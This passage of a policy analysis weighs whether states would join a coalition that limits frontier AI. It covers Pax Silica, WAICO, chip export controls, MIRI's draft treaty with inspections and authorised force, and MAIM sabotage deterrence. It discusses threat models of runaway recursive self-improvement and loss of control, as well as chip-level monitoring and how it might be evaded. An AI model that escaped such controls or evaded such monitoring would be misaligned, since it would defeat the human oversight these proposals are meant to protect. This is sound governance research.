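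| Diffusion rule's cap for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
| G42's authorisation of November 2025 | about 87,500 |
| Preliminary agreement of May 2025, every year | about 1.25 million |

The Carnegie Endowment had warned against relying on separate deals with each country. Officials would have to negotiate dozens of them, with too few staff to judge what each was worth, and might give away valuable technology for small trade concessions. Separate deals are also a poor basis for a club, because each government can hold out for better terms than others got.

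Washington has not settled on a replacement. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a draft rule that the Commerce Department sent to other agencies in February 2026 and withdrew on 13 March. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, the department considered requiring the buyer's country, even if it was a close ally, to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

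### Pax Silica

By then the State Department had started its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven signatories at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE, among others, joined later. Another ten countries joined in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had signed too.

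ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean also counts 25, made up of 24 countries and the EU, and lists Taiwan separately as a participant. The Atlantic Council, writing before the June expansion, reported that Taiwan and the Netherlands had both chosen to take part without signing. They are home to TSMC and ASML, the two companies hardest to replace.

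Members promise very little. The declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), commits them to cooperate more closely on investment security and to take complementary action, "as appropriate", against unfair trade practices. They also recognise the importance of working together to keep sensitive technology from undue foreign access or control. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't promise anyone a specific number of chips or describe a penalty for staying out.

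Members can also invest together in AI projects, and the Atlantic Council mentions "concierge" services that help them buy American AI products. It notes that foreign companies appear ineligible to join the American consortiums that sell those products, which makes the offer less attractive. Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

Nothing in the declaration limits AI development. Thirty-five countries signed a second document, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that signed the statement might have to break that commitment to join a coalition like O'Keefe's or Belfield's.

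The growth of Pax Silica is therefore weak evidence that these states would accept limits. They joined a non-binding initiative that required little of them and offered investment and American goodwill. G42 gave up more by dropping Chinese suppliers and shareholdings, but it did not give up the right to train a model. A country without a frontier developer might well find a cap on training easier to accept than a ban on Chinese equipment, since the cap would not affect anything it does now. Inspectors in its data centres could be harder to accept, and the complaints about the diffusion rule suggest that permanent second-tier status would be too.

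### China's organisation and the pressure to choose

Governments can also turn to China. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them and describes WAICO's aim as making AI beneficial, safe and fair through international cooperation (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The next day Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Neither report mentions caps or inspections.

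Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, explains what the country wants from each side. It hopes the United States will provide advanced technology and invest in its mines, energy and data centres, and Washington wants its minerals in return. China is its neighbour, one of its largest trading partners and a source of more affordable AI.

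In August the State Department prepared to make such countries choose sides. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters report of 14 August, describes an undated draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter warned that membership in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

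Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send the letter, or whether it would change the text first. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as only signalling that Kazakhstan might have to choose, and Kazakhstan was still in both groups. It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter.

Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist whom Haidar interviewed, thinks Kazakhstan is unlikely to give up cooperation with China on AI, though much depends on how far Washington goes. Ending that cooperation could be a much greater sacrifice for Kazakhstan than accepting a cap on training runs it does not plan to carry out. A club that required only limits could let Kazakhstan belong to WAICO as well, as long as it obeyed those limits. By also demanding loyalty, the United States makes joining less attractive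 to the states that should be easiest to recruit.

The next agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, was narrower. The United States, India and eight other Pax Silica partners signed it in mid-November 2026. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

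Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and asks how the partners will pay for and monitor them. Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed, perhaps because a more specific agreement attracts fewer countries, as a higher carbon price does in Nordhaus's model, or because Washington wanted to start with a small group.

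### A second supplier

In Nordhaus's model, an outsider can't escape the tariff by selling elsewhere, because the members' markets are too large to replace. An outsider to an AI club, however, might be able to buy from China. Suppose that losing American chips and models would leave a country 5 per cent worse off, and that the burden of membership, such as licensing and inspections, would leave it 1 per cent worse off. With no other supplier, the country would join. If Chinese suppliers could make up more than 80 per cent of the loss of American technology, it would do better outside. If members also had to give up Chinese technology, at a further loss of 2 per cent, that threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

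China is much closer to replacing American models than to replacing American chips. Huawei can't yet meet demand for its AI chips even inside China. Chinese models are cheap and often open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warned that "good enough" Chinese AI could become the default choice in much of the Global South. DeepSeek had been the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China often supplies the infrastructure too, free or at a much lower price (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

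An open-weight model is also safer to depend on than a foreign company's online service, because nobody can take back a copy that a country has already downloaded. The country would still need chips to run the model and access to later versions to keep up. Reuters reports that Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models, so China may not be a dependable supplier either.

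For now, then, a club would have considerable leverage over most states if it withheld chips, but little if it withheld only models. That leverage would weaken once Huawei had chips to spare, and it would also depend on whether China was a member. In the climate models, a club with China among its founders could sustain a much higher carbon price because outsiders had fewer other markets. An AI club that included China would leave outsiders with almost nowhere to buy advanced chips, but if China were excluded, its companies would gain customers among the states that refused to join.

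### The curbs on Anthropic's models

A state that joins a club to get supplies also has to believe that the supplies will continue. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic, and cut off foreign users. Brittany Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of national security concerns. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the controls lasted three weeks at most. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, later said the aim had been to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

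The episode affected friendly countries that had done nothing to provoke it. Axios quotes Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, as saying that calls for AI sovereignty had already become much more common. Khan thought much of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least on the margin. The EU stressed digital sovereignty after the decision. Helberg called the pursuit of such sovereignty "backward and counterproductive".

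The curbs didn't stop governments from signing American documents. The European Commission joined Pax Silica on 25 June, while the curbs were still in force, and the 35 countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement the same week. But signing required little of them, so their signatures are weak evidence of how far they trust American supply, and their later purchases would be better evidence. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners, and that it was too early to judge the effect of such controls.

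Doubts about supply make joining less valuable. In the earlier example, membership saved a country from a loss of 5 per cent. If the country sees a one-in-four chance that Washington will cut it off anyway, membership saves it only 3.75 per cent on average. If Chinese suppliers could also make up a fifth of the loss, the figure drops to 3 per cent. That is no more than the combined cost of inspections and giving up Chinese technology, so the country would gain nothing by joining. With only one of these problems, it would still be better off as a member.

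In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer also questions whether governments should bet on President Trump's policies when they may not last. The diffusion rule never took full effect and the draft that might have replaced it lasted about two weeks, so a government that had reorganised its technology around either would have wasted the effort.

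### Could money and energy make a contender?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have capital and electricity, two of the things that frontier AI needs. The planned Abu Dhabi campus would have five gigawatts of power, which is what Belfield expected the largest training run to need by 2030. The UAE is also investing abroad. Just Security describes a framework that the UAE signed with France in February 2025 for a one-gigawatt data centre in France, with up to $50 billion of joint investment. If carried out in full, the preliminary agreement on Nvidia chips would bring more computing power into the UAE each year than Huawei's entire output in 2026.

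Most of those chips would belong to American companies, which would also keep the strongest models. G42's share would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for three sites the size of Horinger. The UAE also has skilled developers. Falcon, a model from an Abu Dhabi research institute, briefly led a public ranking of open models in 2023, but the country has not stayed near the frontier since.

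As long as American companies keep racing, a Gulf state that left the coalition would probably not keep up. It has no chip industry, and the chips it had would go out of date within a few years. It could seize the foreign data centres on its territory, a danger the Carnegie Endowment mentions, but doing so would end its supply of new chips and possibly its American protection.

Strict limits would improve those odds considerably, as they would for China. At 40 per cent of full speed, the 35,000 chips in G42's licence could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours. If every member stopped at that ceiling, a rich state with that many chips could overtake them all within weeks, and its q would no longer be close to zero. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that overly generous deals would move a strategically important technology to Gulf states that don't share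 American interests. If a club has strict limits and Washington delivers chips to a state before asking it to accept the limits, that state may already be a contender by the time it is asked.

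## Terms that could bring in a state that wants to win

If an embargo is too weak, a coalition can make membership worth more, ask less of members, make its promises easier to believe, or use force to lower an outsider's odds of winning further than an embargo could. Economists and AI researchers have suggested versions of all four. Most of these measures would do more to persuade the state that is behind than the one that is ahead.

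### Making membership worth more

Suppose members get some benefit that outsiders can't, worth G on the scale where membership was worth 1. Joining then pays when

G > q(V − 1) − D(1 − q).

Suppose q and D are both 0.1. If V is 5, G has to be above 0.31, so the coalition must make membership almost a third more valuable. If V is 10, G has to be above 0.81. If V is only 1.5, the right-hand side is negative, so the coalition doesn't need to add anything.

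The usual suggestion is to share the benefits of AI. In an essay about states outside its proposed agreement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would provide technical help, and the founders would pay for much of the early monitoring. This offer should appeal to small countries, for which monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, but it seems unlikely to be worth a third of everything China has.

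A contender would value its rival's restraint much more than chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft of November 2025, would put the United States and China jointly in charge as the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. Its ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would bind both countries. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so each country could block the other's. MIRI acknowledges that losing the American lead is one of the costs. China would get protection against an American victory, which no chip licence has offered it.

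But an outsider also benefits when its rival holds back, just as every country benefits from another's cuts in carbon emissions. If the United States stopped at the ceiling regardless of what China did, China could be safer without giving up its chance of winning. American restraint therefore adds to G only if it depends on China joining and staying. Washington would probably insist on this condition anyway. The draft's commentary estimates that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

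Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee about what happens after states sign. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power used for training, cap the total in their data centres, or give each other a veto over new kinds of training run. They could also share their best models through secure hardware. The receiving state could use a model privately but not copy its weights, and the developer could not take it back. A sovereignty guarantee is narrower. The leader may pull ahead, but it promises not to develop technology that would defeat other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons.

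Leaders would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because they could keep most of the gains from AI. Aarne and Petrie expect a state that is behind to want a balance-of-power guarantee instead, and to press for it early. By the time somebody invented a weapon that the sovereignty guarantee didn't cover, the laggard could be too weak to object. A balance-of-power guarantee would also reassure the laggard that a pause would not simply return it to a race it was losing. But this guarantee would be demanding for the leader, and even with caps on training, a state with more chips could still use them to run AI systems that search for better algorithms.

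The state that is behind could also offer the leader concessions to sign. In Aarne and Petrie's numerical example, both states value the agreement at 1, but a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning values the race at 1.08 and its rival values it at 0.27. The leader therefore needs a concession worth 0.08, and the rival could give up as much as 0.73 and still gain by signing. China might offer secure supplies of minerals, or accept a smaller share of the permitted computing power. These numbers are encouraging, but a concession that made the United States stronger would bring back the problem of relative gains.

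### Asking for less

A coalition could ban only the most dangerous kind of AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, single out "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. If the coalition banned only this, members could still train models, sell them and put them into weapons, so they would give up far less by joining.

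That should satisfy a government that wants growth. It offers much less to one that expects recursion to bring dominance, because the ban would take away what it wants. The boundary is also hard to enforce, because coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies and no single event marks when people stop directing the work.

MIRI's researchers want broad limits for a different reason. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, so they would set the ceiling low to leave a margin for error. They would also ban some research, because they estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about 15 months, a run at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much computing. A narrow ban is easier to agree on, but on this view it may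 not prevent the disaster that justifies the club.

Members could instead accept different obligations. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) adapts Nordhaus's model so that a small first tier of countries chooses its own carbon price. Every other country must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price, called the match rate, or face tariffs. Iverson assumes that the match rate equals the first tier's share of world output, since countries with a larger combined market can demand more without starting a trade war. With the United States and the European Union in the first tier, the match rate is 42 per cent.

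The matching rule gives the leaders a reason to do more, because when they raise their own price, the second tier has to raise its price too. Each ton the leaders cut at home therefore brings further cuts abroad. The table compares the results with the ideal worldwide policy.

| Arrangement | Carbon price in the US and EU, as a share of the ideal | World emissions cuts, as a share of the ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
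| Each country acts alone | 11% | 7% |
| Ordinary club of the US and EU, which nobody else joins | 22% | 9% |
| Tiered club led by the US and EU | 60% | About 33% |

China gains almost $70 billion a year in the second tier but would lose about $10 billion in the first, because its economy burns so much carbon that the higher carbon price would be very expensive. If China joined the first tier, world emissions would fall further, but the tier's members would choose a lower carbon price (51 per cent of the ideal instead of 60), because fewer countries would be left to match their cuts.

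In an AI agreement, lighter duties make sense for countries that can't compete for the lead. The MIRI draft already exempts clusters with no more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Tiers work less well between contenders, because one with a looser cap on training can overtake the others, whereas a country that makes 42 per cent of the leaders' effort on emissions still helps. Iverson's matching rule may be more useful than his tiers. If China had to tighten its limits each time America did, Washington would get something in return for its restraint.

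### Promises that one member cannot break

Membership is less valuable to a state that fears others will cheat on the limits or that its supplier will cut it off. Verification addresses the fear of cheating. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Members would interview AI researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The commentary estimates that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so tracking many of them seems feasible.

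These rules have a gap, because either contender could veto a surprise inspection of its own sites. Such an inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Both would keep their own intelligence services, and a veto would look like an admission of guilt, but a government might also veto an inspection to protect real military secrets.

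With Aarne and Petrie's tamper-resistant devices, more of the checking would happen on the chips themselves, which could block forbidden work even after being smuggled abroad. Countries that didn't trust each other's designs could use two security processors, one made by each bloc, and the chip would lock if their outputs disagreed. This might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent to 10. Inspectors would also take apart perhaps one device in a thousand. At that rate they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices had been altered, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 had.

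A device that enforces limits on chips could also be used to cut off a country's access to computing. Aarne and Petrie warn that flaws in a licensing mechanism designed by one bloc might let that bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. Beijing voiced a similar fear about the H20. Among other options, they suggest making the power mutual, so that each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing. The United States could then cut China off only by risking its own data centres. China might find this more convincing than a treaty promise, though in a crisis each side would have a new reason to strike first.

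Secure supplies also make cheating easier. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a country with plenty of working chips could break out of an agreement quickly. If the world got rid of its chips and chip factories, a country that wanted to race might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They propose keeping the chips, because people benefit from existing AI, and relying on inspection instead.

The withdrawal rules also try to stop a state from leaving with its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable them during that time. This would make its original promise more credible to the other members, but a hesitant government would see that joining was almost impossible to undo.

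### From embargo to force

MIRI would also make staying outside much less promising. Members would deny outsiders chips, manufacturing equipment and some raw materials. They would ban imports of outsiders' AI services, which would raise D and protect members' companies from competitors that spend less on safety. They would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere. Economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would follow.

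If these failed, MIRI's draft agreement would authorise "protective actions". Any member could act on credible evidence that a state, member or not, was trying to develop superintelligence or was about to start. That member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. The threshold for action is low because the draft treats any unauthorised activity beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, including a company training a commercial model above 10^24 FLOP.

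The draft restricts how members may use this power:

- force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, except in an emergency
- a member may not use it to take territory or change a government
- the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop
- other members may not retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards

The draft bases all this on the right of self-defence, which it extends to attacks made before a threat is complete. The commentary's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in 2025. None of those targets had nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state that had not joined would not have signed the promise not to retaliate.

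This agreement differs from Nordhaus's club, whose non-members pay a tariff but can burn as much coal as they like. A country that refuses to join this agreement is still barred from the AI race. MIRI's researchers reply that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and that stating the threat of force openly makes it more effective and harder to abuse. Their argument is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe, but a government that doubts the danger would see two great powers claiming the right to bomb its data centres.

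The threat is weakest between those two powers. Since the Executive Council acts by consensus, it can't condemn either power without that power's consent. If one cheated, the other would have to rely on its own ability to stop the project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the great powers are already close to that position, with or without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others with AI should expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. Its rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants and, if necessary, bomb them. Burying a data centre for protection could make construction take three to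 five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid. They propose that governments agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time.

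Sabotage lowers q. With D at 0.1, the table shows how likely sabotage must be to stop a project for joining to be the better choice.

| Value of the prize (V) | q = 0.1 without sabotage | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0% | 17% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 96% |

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that a state that gives up a project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is destroyed. If so, D is zero, and a state loses nothing by trying, however slim its odds. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its rivals could escalate if it carried on. The threat of escalation restores a penalty, but it also brings a risk of war.

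Detection is another difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a regime of mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts the proposal with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear red line. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), notes that it requires some level of progress that rivals can detect in time to stop. He fears that recursive self-improvement could be over in days or weeks.

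Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. This is a fair answer about red lines but a weaker one about detection, because rivals can see when a power grid fails but may not see software improving inside a data centre that looks the same as it did last month.

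On the risk of war, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for tensions that any race to superintelligence would create. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, can't say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater nuclear risk. They expect deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. So the deterrent threat is least believable early on, when there is still plenty of time to carry it out.

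Rehman and colleagues also call the policy "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description fits the state seeking dominance, whose rivals would be defending themselves. They also see sabotage as a route to agreement, because a wary government won't accept a halt unless somebody can detect and stop violations. That seems right about strict limits, but it means the club would depend on a military threat that chips could not replace.

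### Pressure on the leading state

Little of this pressure works on the United States. If its odds of winning are 0.7, then even for a modest prize of V = 1.5, a penalty would have to take more than everything it has to make joining worthwhile (the required D is 1.17). The coalition would have to lower the United States' odds of winning, which few countries could do.

The obvious candidates are Taiwan, home to TSMC, the Netherlands, home to ASML, and South Korea. MIRI notes that South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung share most of the market for high-bandwidth memory with the American company Micron. If all three governments cut off supplies together, American developers would run short of new chips within a few years.

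But the suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection. In the 1970s both gave up nuclear programmes rather than lose that protection, so they are unlikely to risk it now to slow American AI. They and the Netherlands also take part in Pax Silica. American developers would still have the world's largest stock of chips while the shortage took effect.

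China has more freedom to act. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them. The American Commerce Secretary later linked the return of Nvidia's sales in China to Chinese supplies of key materials, which suggests that China can use these supplies to get chip controls relaxed. But limits on America's own AI development would be a far larger concession, and a long embargo would give other countries a reason to open mines and refineries. China could also sabotage American data centres, at the risk of war.

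Climate models show the same difficulty. Iverson finds that the United States is the hardest member of the tiered club to hold to the agreed carbon price. The European Union would have to threaten it with a tariff of more than 7 per cent, or a little under 4 per cent if Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia joined in. If no member made the threat, the club would still achieve about 16 per cent of the ideal emissions cuts, half as much as with full cooperation. A strict AI club could not settle for partial compliance from its leader, because the leader could still win.

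Washington has so little to fear from a penalty that its decision would rest mainly on how dangerous it thought superintelligence was. If nobody can punish it (D = 0), it gains by joining when it puts the risk of losing control above 33 per cent for V = 1.5, or above 80 per cent for V = 5. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. MIRI's researchers concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency and other undemanding measures, and adding stricter ones as concern grows.

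The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would also give the United States less reason to race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threats of preventive war. If Washington believed it could survive coming second, it could accept limits without being certain that China would never cheat.

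The United States would still need China to accept the limits too. Even a badly frightened American government would gain little by stopping alone if a Chinese company could catch up within six months and run the same risk. MIRI's researchers think that a halt by only those two countries would last just a couple of years before another developer caught up. An American president would sign to secure restraint from China and everyone else, and would care much more about who could inspect a site like Horinger than about any supply of chips.
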